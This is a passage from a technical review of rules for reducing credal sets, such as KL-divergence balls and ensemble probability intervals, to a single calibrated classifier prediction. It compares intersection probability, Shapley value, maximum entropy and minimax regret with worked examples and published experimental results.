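Wang and colleagues argue against relying on the plain mean because ensembles and Bayesian networks often supply no more than five outputs, a small sample to average. When the outputs conflict, the mean can also be confidently wrong even though a minority of the networks was right. They accept that the mean always lies inside the intervals, but object that it doesn't use the bounds.

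The bounds don't depend on how many networks support each output. Suppose four networks output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and a fifth outputs (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). The plain mean is (0.74, 0.20, 0.06), while the intersection probability is (0.50, 0.425, 0.075), which gives the fifth network as much influence as the other four together. That helps if the fifth network picked up something the others missed, but hurts if it is a bad network. Adding networks never narrows the intervals, so in a large ensemble the result depends on the most extreme outputs.

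An ensemble limits the problem with many classes. The outputs of five networks add up to 5, so the upper ends add up to at most 5, compared with more than 13 in the ball with a thousand unlikely classes.

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also builds a box from ensemble outputs, and notes that the smallest convex set around the outputs always lies inside the box. The two are identical when there are two classes, but with more classes the box usually contains distributions that are not mixtures of the networks' outputs.

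### The centre of a set around p is usually not p

The centre of a set built around a base prediction p is not always p. Miranda and Montes (2018), in *Shapley and Banzhaf values as probability transformations*, show this for two of the older models, ε-contamination and pari-mutuel. With p = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and a distortion of 0.3, the centre is (0.17, 0.24, 0.59) under contamination and (0.08, 0.145, 0.775) under pari-mutuel. They prove that the centre equals p only if p is uniform, for contamination and for pari-mutuel with a small enough distortion.

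The contamination set mixes p with every possible distribution, so its centre, (1 − ε)pₖ + ε/K, is closer to uniform than p is. The centre of the pari-mutuel set, (1 + δ)pₖ − δ/K, is further from uniform than p. The table gives the intersection probability for these and other sets around the running example, each with a distortion or radius of 0.1.

| Set around (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Cat | Fox | Dog |
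|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) ball | 0.651 | 0.216 | 0.133 |
| ε-contamination | 0.663 | 0.213 | 0.123 |
| KL(q‖p) ball | 0.672 | 0.208 | 0.120 |
| α-divergence ball, α = 2 | 0.693 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Total variation | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| α-divergence ball, α = 5 | 0.735 | 0.169 | 0.096 |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.737 | 0.187 | 0.077 |

The choice of set thus decides whether the rule makes the classifier less confident or more. With two classes and a small radius, the midpoint of an α-divergence ball is approximately

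p + (2 − α)(1 − 2p)γ/3

For p above ½, the interval's midpoint is less than p when α is below 2 and greater when α is above 2. At α = 2 the interval is symmetric around p, so the midpoint is p unless the interval has reached 0 or 1. The intersection probability therefore corrects an overconfident base model only if α is below 2. The correction is small and proportional to γ. With γ = 0.1, the KL ball lowers a confidence of 0.9 by about 0.03.

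### The Shapley value and the pignistic transformation

Miranda and Montes get their centres from cooperative game theory. Each class is a player, and the lower probability of a group of classes is the payoff the group can guarantee for itself. The problem is to divide a total payoff of 1 fairly among the classes.

The Shapley value adds players to a group one at a time, gives each the amount by which it raises the group's guaranteed payoff, and averages these amounts over all orders. In the weather example, if rain joins first, then sun, then cloud, rain gets its lower probability, 0.1. "Rain or sun" has a lower probability of 0.3, so sun gets 0.2, and cloud gets the remaining 0.7. Averaging over all six orders gives (0.333, 0.283, 0.383).

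The pignistic transformation gives the same answer through a different calculation. It comes from Philippe Smets's transferable belief model, which keeps beliefs imprecise until someone has to place a bet. The transformation starts with the division used in the non-specificity measure, which splits a total of 1 among single classes and groups of classes. Here rain gets 0.1, sun 0.1 and cloud 0.2. The groups "rain or sun" and "rain or cloud" get 0.1 each, and the group of all three classes gets the remaining 0.4. The transformation then splits each group's portion equally among its members, so rain ends up with 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.133 = 0.333.

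The intersection probability adds up the 0.6 assigned to groups of classes and divides it among the classes in proportion to the widths of their intervals. Cuzzolin shows that the two rules agree when all the groups that are assigned some probability contain the same number of classes. They therefore agree for ε-contamination, where the only such group is the set of all classes.

### Comparing the centres

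Montes compares the Shapley value with the corner mean, the incenter and the contraction centre. The incenter is the centre of the largest total-variation ball that fits inside the set. The contraction centre is the point that remains as the lower probabilities of all events rise and the upper ones fall by the same amount. If an event's probability becomes exact, it stays fixed while the bounds on the other events keep moving.

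| Centre of the weather box | Rain | Sun | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.333 | 0.283 | 0.383 |
| Intersection probability | 0.325 | 0.288 | 0.388 |
| Uniform mean | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.395 |
| Incenter and contraction centre | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Corner mean | 0.260 | 0.320 | 0.420 |

All of them predict cloud, but they disagree about whether rain is likelier than sun. The corner mean differs most from the others because two of the box's corners coincide at (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and the corner mean counts them once. If the upper probability of rain were 0.699 instead of 0.7, these corners would separate, and the corner mean for rain would jump from 0.260 to 0.333. The Shapley value counts the shared corner twice, so it would not jump. Montes notes that the Shapley value and the corner mean agree when the box has the maximum number of distinct corners, which is six for three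 classes.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: the shares add up to 1, classes that contribute equally get equal shares, a class that never contributes gets nothing, and the centre of a mixture of two lower probabilities is the same mixture of their centres (linearity). The other three centres satisfy every axiom except linearity. All four centres give the uniform distribution for the whole simplex, and they coincide for ε-contamination and pari-mutuel sets in which every class has a positive lower probability.

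| Centre | Always in the set | Always unique | Linear | Free of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corner mean | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Incenter | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Contraction centre | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The Shapley value always lies in the set if the set contains every distribution that respects its lower probabilities and those lower probabilities are 2-monotone. They are 2-monotone if, for any events A and B, the lower probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B" add up to at least the lower probability of A plus that of B. Sets defined by a probability interval for each class always meet both conditions.

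A long, narrow set can have more than one incenter. In one of Montes's examples, the probability intervals for the three classes are [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.25] and [0.1, 0.35]. The largest ball that fits inside the set can have its centre anywhere on the line segment between (0.575, 0.175, 0.25) and (0.65, 0.175, 0.175). The contraction centre is the midpoint of that segment, (0.6125, 0.175, 0.2125).

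These axioms do not settle which centre a classifier should use, since linearity matters in dividing a payoff but has no obvious bearing on calibration. Cost is a more practical difference. In general, the Shapley value needs the lower probability of every group of classes, and with a thousand classes there are about 10³⁰¹ groups. For three classes, Miranda and Montes give a short formula:

qₖ = 1/3 + (lₖ + uₖ)/2 − Σ (lⱼ + uⱼ)/6

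For the KL ball in the running example, the formula gives (0.674, 0.209, 0.117). The probability of cat is 0.674 with the Shapley value, 0.671 with the uniform mean and 0.672 with the intersection probability. With three classes and a radius this small, it hardly matters which one the phone uses.

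## What does choosing the maximum-entropy distribution do?

The maximum-entropy rule picks the member of a credal set with the highest Shannon entropy, whereas the intersection probability and the other central points take the middle of the set. A distribution's entropy equals ln K minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so the rule picks the member closest to uniform in KL divergence. In a KL ball, this amounts to dividing the base model's scores by a number greater than 1 before softmax.

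### Deriving the answer for a KL ball

If the ball contains the uniform distribution, that is the maximum-entropy choice, because no distribution has a higher entropy. This happens when γ is at least KL(uniform‖p), which is 0.324 for p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). For a smaller γ, the chosen distribution lies on the edge of the ball, because from any interior point a small step toward uniform would raise the entropy without leaving the ball.

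The method of Lagrange multipliers finds such a point by subtracting a penalty for each constraint. Here the constraints are that the divergence equals γ and that the probabilities add up to 1, so the function to maximise is

H(q) − λ(KL(q‖p) − γ) − μ(Σ qₖ − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each qₖ is zero:

−ln qₖ − 1 − λ(ln qₖ − ln pₖ + 1) − μ = 0

Collecting terms gives (1 + λ) ln qₖ = λ ln pₖ + constant, where the constant is the same for every class. Therefore

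qₖ = pₖˢ / Σ pⱼˢ, with s = λ/(1 + λ)

The multiplier λ is positive, so s lies between 0 and 1. Because entropy is concave and the ball is convex, this solution is the only maximum.

For γ = 0.1, s is about 0.43. Raising 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to that power gives 0.858, 0.501 and 0.372, which sum to 1.730. Dividing by the total gives (0.496, 0.289, 0.215). The entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.04, and the divergence from p is 0.100, as required. Bisection finds s quickly because the divergence falls steadily as s rises from 0 to 1.

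| Radius γ | s | Cat | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.636 | 0.231 | 0.132 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.556 | 0.266 | 0.177 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.496 | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.411 | 0.316 | 0.273 |
| 0.324 or more | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Even a tiny ball noticeably changes the prediction when we choose the maximum-entropy member. For small γ, this member's shift away from p grows with √γ, whereas the intersection probability shifts in proportion to γ. At γ = 0.01, the intersection probability still gives cat 0.697, but the maximum-entropy member gives 0.636.

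The maximum-entropy distribution in the KL(p‖q) ball has no such formula, because the condition for a maximum contains both qₖ and ln qₖ. A numerical search at γ = 0.1 gives about (0.489, 0.282, 0.229). No single power of p produces this result, because the ratio of cat to fox would need s = 0.44 and the ratio of cat to dog would need s = 0.39.

### A separate temperature for each input

The formula pₖˢ / Σ pⱼˢ is equivalent to temperature scaling, which divides every score by a temperature T before softmax, where T = 1/s. In the running example, T is about 2.3, so the scores 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become 0.84, 0.30 and 0.

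Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe the same result with the objective and constraint swapped. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the one with the smallest KL(q‖p) is a tempered version of p. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a version in which the entropy must rise by at least a set amount, and uses it to make less overconfident training targets for language models.

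Mattei and Loureiro also prove that a higher temperature always raises the entropy and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the scores that never changes the predicted class. The maximum-entropy member of a KL ball therefore keeps the base model's ranking of the classes, unless that member is uniform.

In ordinary temperature scaling, the designer chooses one temperature for all inputs by minimising the loss on held-out labels. The maximum-entropy rule gives each input its own temperature, which depends on γ and p.

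| Base prediction | Radius at which the answer is uniform | Answer at γ = 0.1 | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.98 | (0.891, 0.055, 0.055) | 1.6 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.32 | (0.496, 0.289, 0.215) | 2.3 |
| (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.02 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | Infinite |

The most confident prediction gets the lowest temperature, so a confident but wrong prediction keeps most of its confidence. A nearly undecided prediction loses its ranking of the classes.

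A fitted temperature can also be below 1, which makes an underconfident model more confident. The maximum-entropy temperature is always at least 1, so the rule makes an underconfident model even less confident. The rule doesn't use labels, so two base models with the same γ and the same output p get the same temperature, even if only one is overconfident.

The temperatures differ between inputs because each input has its own ball. If the divergence instead only has to be at most γ on average over all inputs, the problem has one multiplier λ, every input gets the same s, and the result is ordinary temperature scaling. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) proves a related result for models that label every pixel of an image. Using one temperature for the dataset, one per image or one per pixel maximises entropy under a constraint on the dataset, each image or each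 pixel, respectively.

### The best defence against the worst case

The main argument for maximum entropy comes from decision theory. Suppose a forecaster predicts a and the correct class turns out to be x. The log loss is −ln aₓ, so giving the correct class a probability of 0.7 costs 0.357 and giving it 0.1 costs 2.303. If the classes follow a distribution q, the expected loss is

L(q, a) = −Σ qₖ ln aₖ = H(q) + KL(q‖a)

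Even a forecaster who knows q has an expected log loss of H(q). The divergence is the extra expected log loss from predicting a instead of q.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004) treat forecasting as a game in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*. The forecaster picks a prediction a, an opponent called Nature picks a distribution q from the credal set, and the forecaster incurs a loss of L(q, a). If the set is closed and convex, under very general conditions the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss is the set's maximum-entropy member, m. They trace this result for log loss back at least to Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

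The first half of the proof is that no prediction a can guarantee an expected loss below H(m). Nature can always pick m, and the expected loss is then L(m, a) = H(m) + KL(m‖a), which is at least H(m).

Second, predicting m guarantees an expected loss of at most H(m) for every distribution in the set. If q is any other member, a small step from m toward q stays inside the set because the set is convex. The entropy initially changes at the rate L(q, m) − H(m), which cannot be positive because m has the highest entropy in the set. So L(q, m) is at most H(m).

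When both sides choose m, neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call such a pair a saddle point. The forecaster's best prediction is in the set, even though the forecaster could have chosen one outside it.

The table shows the expected log loss in the running example when the labels follow each of three members of the ball. The third is the member with the lowest entropy.

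| Distribution of the labels | Loss from predicting p | Loss from predicting m | Unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = (0.496, 0.289, 0.215) | 1.137 | 1.037 | 1.037 |
| p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.802 | 0.893 | 0.802 |
| (0.884, 0.090, 0.026) | 0.519 | 0.771 | 0.419 |

Predicting m instead of p lowers the worst-case loss from 1.137 to 1.037, a reduction equal to the radius. It raises the loss by 0.091 if the base model was right and by 0.252 if it was as underconfident as the ball allows.

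Choosing the maximum-entropy member can give a poor prediction if the set is not convex. Suppose the set contains only (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), as in the tennis match where one player is far better but nobody knows which. Both members have the same entropy, 0.325. Predicting the first gives an expected loss of 2.083 if the second is true, while predicting (0.5, 0.5), which is outside the set, gives an expected loss of 0.693 whichever is true. Adding all mixtures of the two members makes the set convex, and (0.5, 0.5) becomes its maximum-entropy member.

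Log loss needs extra care because it has no upper limit. Grünwald and Dawid's simplest theorem covers only bounded losses, but they prove others for unbounded losses like this one. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, extend the argument to density matrices, the quantum counterpart of probability distributions, and keep the loss finite by excluding matrices too close to zero. Infinite loss is not a problem for the KL ball, because m gives every class a positive probability whenever p does.

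### Other losses have other entropies

Grünwald and Dawid define the generalised entropy of q, for any loss, as the lowest expected loss that someone who knows q can achieve. For log loss, this is Shannon entropy. The argument for log loss also applies to other losses, so the member of the set with the highest generalised entropy leads to the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss.

The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Its generalised entropy is 1 − Σ qₖ². Zero–one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its generalised entropy is 1 minus the largest probability. For the KL ball in the running example, the three losses select similar members.

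| Loss | Generalised entropy | Member with the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −Σ qₖ ln qₖ | (0.496, 0.289, 0.215) |
| Brier score | 1 − Σ qₖ² | (0.493, 0.298, 0.209) |
| Zero–one loss | 1 − max qₖ | (0.485, 0.343, 0.172) |

Only the distribution that minimizes worst-case log loss is a tempered version of p. Tempering p does not minimize the worst-case Brier score, although the difference is negligible here.

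With zero–one loss, finding the highest-entropy member of the set may not be enough to choose a safe prediction. Suppose a coin could have any bias. The highest-entropy member is the fair coin, for which "heads" and "tails" are equally good guesses. But someone who always guesses heads could be wrong every time, and only a random guess with equal chances guarantees an error rate of one half. Farnia and Tse (2016) meet the same problem in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, which extends the theory to predictions that depend on an input, so they allow randomised decision rules. For zero–one loss they can guarantee only that some optimal decision for the highest-entropy distribution is safe, but every such decision is safe for losses whose optimal decisions change continuously with the distribution.

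### Loss or regret?

Part of the worst-case loss is nobody's fault. Since L(q, a) = H(q) + KL(q‖a), Nature can raise the payment by picking a distribution with high entropy, even though no forecast could have avoided that part of the loss. Regret leaves it out and counts only the extra loss relative to someone who knows q:

L(q, a) − H(q) = KL(q‖a)

The prediction with the lowest worst-case regret is therefore the centre of the smallest KL ball that contains the set. If the set is itself a KL ball around p, this prediction is p whenever γ is at most −ln(max pₖ), which is 0.357 in the running example.

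To prove it, we can start at p and move probability toward one class k, shrinking the others in proportion. The divergence grows from 0 at p to −ln pₖ when class k has probability 1. Since −ln pₖ is at least γ for every class, each path reaches the edge of the ball. In the running example, the three paths reach it at about (0.887, 0.075, 0.038), (0.529, 0.395, 0.076) and (0.578, 0.165, 0.257).

These three members surround p, and weights of about 0.446, 0.326 and 0.228 average them back to exactly p. For any prediction a, an identity in Grünwald and Dawid shows that the average regret over these members, with the same weights, is

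γ + KL(p‖a)

If a differs from p, this average exceeds γ, so at least one of the three regrets does too. Every member of the ball lies within γ of p, so predicting p gives a worst-case regret of exactly γ, which is lower than for any other prediction.

For the same ball and the same log loss, minimizing worst-case loss lowers the probability of cat from 0.7 to 0.496, while minimizing worst-case regret leaves it at 0.7. The worst-case regret is 0.10 for p and 0.35 for m. If the designer wants to minimize worst-case regret, building a KL ball of moderate size and reducing it to one distribution returns the original prediction.

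The condition on γ fails for very confident predictions. For p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the limit is −ln 0.98 = 0.020. At γ = 0.1, the ball includes the distribution that gives cat probability 1, and no member more confident in cat than p is far enough from p to balance the less confident members. The minimax-regret prediction is then about (0.945, 0.028, 0.028), which lies between p and the maximum-entropy member, where cat has probability 0.891. If γ is so large that the ball fills the simplex, both criteria give the uniform distribution.

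Sets of other shapes have no built-in centre, but minimising regret finds one. For the triangle from three networks, it gives (0.702, 0.207, 0.091), which has the same divergence, 0.060, from all three outputs. Grünwald and Dawid show that when the regret game has a saddle point, the best prediction is a mixture of members that all lie equally far from that prediction. The maximum-entropy member of the triangle gives cat only 0.63 and lies on the edge furthest from certainty about cat.

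A forecaster could also measure the extra loss relative to the base model's prediction, p. The best prediction is then p for any set that contains p, because predicting p never adds any loss and any other prediction does worse than p if p is true.

Whether worst-case loss or regret is the right criterion depends on the purpose. Log loss is, up to a constant, the length of the code needed to store an outcome. Someone who must reserve enough storage for compressed data cares about the total length, including the unavoidable part, so worst-case loss is the right criterion. In the phone-and-data-centre system, the designers want the small model to do nearly as well as the large one would, so their goal is closer to minimizing regret.

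### Objections

Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and warn that rules based on the worst case have problems of their own.

One such problem is that the maximum-entropy distribution lies on the edge of the ball, so it depends heavily on the radius. In the earlier calibration example with nine photographs, lowering the miscoverage rate from 0.2 to 0.1 raised γ from 0.10 to 0.31 because of one high score. The maximum-entropy probability of cat would fall from 0.50 to 0.34, barely above the uniform probability. Most references lie much closer to p than the edge does, because a conformal radius is a high percentile of past divergences. The median score in that example was 0.05. A point on the edge can be defended as the worst case, but it is farther from p than a typical reference.

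The designer could instead choose γ by minimising the loss on held-out labels. That may well give better probabilities, but the ball would then only be a way to fit temperatures and would lose its coverage guarantee.

The rule also takes its prediction from the least informative member of the set, so one dissenting network can change the label. Suppose four networks output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and a fifth outputs (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), as in the earlier example. The maximum-entropy member of the smallest convex set containing these outputs is about (0.434, 0.487, 0.079), so the predicted label becomes fox although four of the five networks give cat 90%. A KL ball around one prediction cannot reverse the ranking like this, but sets built from several networks can. One defence of the rule is that every member of the set should be plausible, so a designer who considers the fifth network implausible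 should remove it before applying the rule. The label then depends on the rule for admitting members, and a small change to that rule can change the label.

Dividing the classes differently also changes the prediction. Suppose the designer splits fox into red fox and arctic fox, and the base model gives each of them 0.1. The ball still allows the same probabilities for cat, dog and the two foxes combined. But the maximum-entropy member now gives cat 0.485 and each of the other three classes 0.172. The foxes' combined probability rises from 0.289 to 0.343, and dog's falls from 0.215 to 0.172, with no new evidence about the photograph.

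This weakness affects the intersection probability more when there are many unlikely classes. In the earlier example with a thousand such classes, the intersection probability gives them a total probability of 0.43, compared with 0.03 for the maximum-entropy member.

Measuring entropy relative to a reference distribution removes the dependence on how the designer divides the classes, provided that when a class is split, its reference probability is divided among the new classes. The designer then has to choose a reference. A uniform reference over the original classes gives the same answer as maximizing ordinary entropy over them, and the most obvious candidate, the base prediction p, gives back p.

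Maximum entropy also conflicts with the usual way of learning from evidence, an old criticism that Grünwald and Dawid accept for their generalised version too. If we learn that the animal is not a dog after the classifier has reduced the ball to (0.496, 0.289, 0.215), removing dog and rescaling gives cat 0.632. If the classifier instead removes dog from every member of the ball and then picks the one with the highest entropy, cat gets 0.565. The two orders should give the same result. Keeping the whole set until all the evidence is in avoids the inconsistency, though the final probability may be more cautious than necessary.

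Another argument for maximum entropy relies on counting rather than worst cases. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (Balsubramani, 2024) presents this argument, which comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's work of 1877. Among long sequences of n labels, the number in which the classes occur with frequencies q is roughly e^(nH(q)). Almost all the sequences whose frequencies lie in the set therefore have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy member. This treats every sequence as equally probable, which is reasonable without other information, but the classifier has a base model. If the labels come from the model's prediction p, the probability of observing frequencies q is roughly e^(−n KL(q‖p)), and the most probable member of a ball around p is p itself. For such a ball, Boltzmann's argument therefore favours leaving the prediction unchanged.

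## Which reduction rule gives the best predictions in experiments?

Huang and colleagues reduced the same credal sets to each of three predictions, the intersection probability, the uniform mean and the maximum-entropy member. The intersection probability had the lowest ECE in both of their tests. Simple calculations explain why it beats maximum entropy, but they also suggest that it should barely differ from the uniform mean. Huang and colleagues did not test the alternative that takes the least computation, dividing the small model's scores by one fitted temperature.

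### The tests and their results

The image test used photographs of airplanes, cars and birds from CIFAR-10. The base model was Mini-VGG-8, a small image network, with the output of the larger ResNet-18 as the reference. The text test used the small and large versions of a DeBERTa language model on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Huang and colleagues calibrated α-divergence balls to contain the larger model's output at target rates from 80% to 95%, and repeated the measurements for several values of α.

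They also tested the Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method that takes little compute. It puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, wider in directions where the training loss rises slowly, and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. The table shows roughly how much lower the ECE was with the intersection probability.

| Test | Compared with the base model | Compared with the Laplace approximation |
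|---|---|---|
| Images | 4 points | 3 points |
| Sentence pairs | 5 points | 2 points |

These figures imply that the Laplace approximation alone removed about one point of ECE on images and three on sentence pairs.

The gains on images held for coverage targets between 85% and 92%. The ball stayed close to the base prediction at lower targets, and both ECE and accuracy got worse at higher ones. The gains on sentence pairs depended less on the target and on α. The best α was above 1 in both tests, but very large values made the results worse.

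Huang and colleagues compared the three rules by fixing the target at 90% and varying α. The intersection probability consistently had the lowest ECE and was also the most accurate on sentence pairs. They show the results as curves without stating the margins. Huang's thesis repeats these experiments without adding a new baseline.

### Why a small correction works better

The rules differ in how much they lower the base model's confidence. The table shows the probability of the top class for three base predictions, using the KL ball with γ = 0.1. The equivalent temperature is the temperature that would give the same top probability.

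| Base prediction | Intersection probability | Equivalent temperature | Maximum entropy | Equivalent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.935 | 1.4 | 0.891 | 1.6 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.672 | 1.1 | 0.496 | 2.3 |
| (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.395 | 1.1 | 0.333 | Infinite |

Suppose the base model outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for many photographs and is right about 66% of them, so it is overconfident by 4 points. The intersection probability reduces this gap to about 1 point. The maximum-entropy member makes the model underconfident by 16 points, and ECE penalises underconfidence as much as overconfidence. Maximum entropy would be a better correction than the intersection probability only if the model were right on fewer than about 58% of these photographs.

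The intersection probability has its highest equivalent temperature where the base model is most confident, while maximum entropy has its highest where the model is already unsure. The intersection probability therefore suits a model whose overconfidence grows with its confidence.

These results are consistent with the worst-case argument for maximum entropy, which gives an upper bound on the expected log loss if the labels follow the least favourable distribution in the set. Huang and colleagues measured average calibration on ordinary test data, where the reference is usually much closer to the base prediction than the edge of the ball is.

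### Why very large sets hurt

The radius can jump when the coverage target rises. Suppose the large model outputs (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). If the small model outputs (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the two agree on the label and the calibration score is 0.10. If it outputs (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), they disagree and the score is 0.97. When the models disagree on 8% of the inputs, the ball can exclude all the disagreements at a 90% target but has to include some at 95%, so the radius must become several times larger. This could explain why the image results got worse above 92%, although Huang and colleagues do not report how often their two models disagreed.

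The next table shows the probability of cat for the running example as the radius grows.

| Radius γ | Intersection probability | Uniform mean | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.672 | 0.671 | 0.496 |
| 0.3 | 0.603 | 0.594 | 0.347 |
| 0.7 | 0.475 | 0.464 | 0.333 |

At γ = 0.7, all three rules lower confidence by more than 20 points. Every input gets the same radius, so a few large disagreements in the calibration data reduce the confidence of all predictions, including the correct ones.

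The intersection probability and the uniform mean differ by at most about 0.01 in this table, so there is little reason to expect a large gap in ECE between them with three classes and a KL ball. The advantage over the uniform mean that Huang and colleagues found may be small, or may come partly from how they approximated the average over the ball. It is much weaker evidence than the advantage over maximum entropy, which the calculations predict.

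The effect of α has a similar explanation. At a fixed radius, as shown earlier, a value somewhat above 1 corrects less than KL, while a large value can make an overconfident model even more confident. Recalibrating the radius for each α changes the size of the correction, so this explanation of the curves is also only likely.

### Why the label should not change

When the set of plausible predictions is a ball around one base prediction, none of the three rules can reverse the order of two classes. For example, if the base model gives cat a higher probability than fox, none of the rules will give fox a higher probability than cat.

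The intersection probability gives cat at least as high a probability as fox. This is because it picks the point the same fraction of the way along both intervals and, as shown earlier, both ends of a class's interval rise with its base probability.

The proof for the other two rules relies on swapping the probabilities of cat and fox. Take any member q of the ball that ranks fox above cat, and exchange the two values. The KL divergence from p falls by

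(q_fox − q_cat) ln(p_cat/p_fox)

This is positive, so the swapped distribution is also in the ball. For example, swapping the first two probabilities of (0.35, 0.45, 0.20) reduces its divergence from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) from 0.261 to 0.136. The same holds for every f-divergence because f is convex, so pairing the larger probability with the larger base probability never increases the divergence.

Every member of the ball that gives fox a higher probability than cat therefore has a mirror image in the ball that gives cat the higher probability by the same margin. The average of each pair gives the two classes equal probability. The remaining members give cat at least as much probability as fox, so the uniform mean cannot rank fox first.

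The maximum-entropy member cannot favour fox. If it did, swapping the two probabilities would give another member of the ball with the same entropy. The ball is convex, so it would also contain the average of the two members, which would have a higher entropy.

The rules can still produce ties. In the running example, the maximum-entropy member becomes uniform once γ reaches 0.32. The intersection probability gives cat and fox the same value only once γ reaches −ln 0.2 (about 1.61), because both intervals then run from 0 to 1. The uniform mean gives them the same value only at γ = 2.30, when the ball fills the simplex.

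### Where the accuracy losses may come from

If reduction cannot change the top class, it can change accuracy only through ties or numerical error. Yet Huang and colleagues report that accuracy is lower for large sets and differs between the rules. They did not test the following explanation, which is an inference from the proof.

Maximum entropy can lose accuracy because of ties. When the ball contains the uniform distribution, the rule returns it, and the label depends on how the software breaks the tie, typically by taking the first class in the list. With three equally common classes, that label is right about a third of the time. As the radius grows, the least confident predictions tie first because they are closest to uniform, but a large radius also produces ties for fairly confident predictions.

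Exact ties are much rarer under the intersection probability. Even at γ = 1, they can occur only if the second most likely class has a base probability of at least 0.37. Losses under this rule are more likely to come from approximating the ball with a finite list of distributions. For example, with the base prediction (0.405, 0.400, 0.195), γ = 0.1 and a grid with steps of 0.01, the top two classes both get the interval 0.20 to 0.62. Their intersection probabilities are then equal, so the rule no longer identifies the top class. A regular grid can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two classes, because swapping their values in any grid point gives another grid point. Random sampling can reverse the order, since the sample may include a distribution but not the one with those two values swapped.

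Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, 2025) offer some evidence for a numerical cause. They note that the image code released by Huang and colleagues uses a discretised simplex. In their own experiments, some general-purpose solvers reported convergence but returned wrong class bounds, so they used one-variable equations based on the two-class reduction instead. Rerunning the original experiments with exact bounds and a stated rule for ties would test the explanation directly.

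### A later test with ten classes

Caprio and colleagues also tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with ten classes. They trained three networks, using the average of their outputs as the reference and the first network as the base model. They calibrated on 5,000 images, and the KL-like ball with α = 0.9 contained the reference for 89.8% of the test images, against a target of 90%.

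The method's accuracy was 97.27%, the same as the single base network's, while the average of the three networks had 98.11%. This is expected from the ordering argument, though taking the label directly from the base network would give the same accuracy. The result also shows a limit of the whole approach, since a ball around a weaker model can transfer information about confidence from a stronger one but keeps the weaker model's label.

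Their main comparison covers accuracy and the number of classes that a set leaves open, not ECE, so it does not test the ranking of the reduction rules. The ranking also may not carry over to tasks with many classes. In the earlier example with a top-class probability of 0.9, the intersection probability fell from 0.871 with one other class to 0.746 with a thousand. Maximum entropy gives 0.743 in both cases, so with a thousand other classes the two rules give almost the same result, and the intersection probability loses most of the milder correction that explained its success with three classes.

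### Sets built from several networks

When the set comes from an ensemble, reducing it to one prediction can rank the classes differently than the ensemble's mean does. Suppose four networks give cat a probability of 0.65 and dog 0.35, while a fifth gives cat 0.10. The mean for cat is 0.54, but the intersection probability is the midpoint of the interval from 0.10 to 0.65, which is 0.375. The predicted label changes from cat to dog, so reduction can raise or lower accuracy.

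Wang and colleagues compared the intersection probability with the plain mean in their tests of the credal wrapper. Over 15 runs, the intersection probability generally had a lower ECE. The tests used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, versions of two standard photograph collections with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-10-C, the sets of predictions came from five-member ensembles and two kinds of Bayesian network, with the VGG16 and ResNet-18 architectures. On both collections, sets also came from ensembles of three larger architectures, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B2 and ViT-Base.

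They also varied the number of ResNet-50 networks from 3 to 25 on CIFAR-10-C. The intersection probability kept its advantage at every ensemble size, and adding networks generally lowered the ECE.

A likely reason is that corrupted images make the networks disagree. When a few networks differ from the rest, the intersection probability becomes less confident than the plain mean, which reduces the ECE if the mean is overconfident.

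The effect needs at least three networks. With two, the ends of each interval are the two networks' outputs, so its midpoint is their average. These averages already add up to 1, so β is ½ and the intersection probability equals the plain mean.

Wang and colleagues compared only the intersection probability and the plain mean, so their results do not rank all three reduction rules. Their ECE results also cover only corrupted images. On clean images, an ensemble's mean may already be well calibrated or underconfident, and lowering its confidence further could then raise the ECE. A lower ECE also does not show which rule picks the correct class more often, since the two rules can disagree about the top class.

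On clean data, Caprio and colleagues chose the class with the highest lower probability over the set spanned by their three MNIST networks. This rule was 98.11% accurate, the same as the plain mean of those networks.

### The missing baseline

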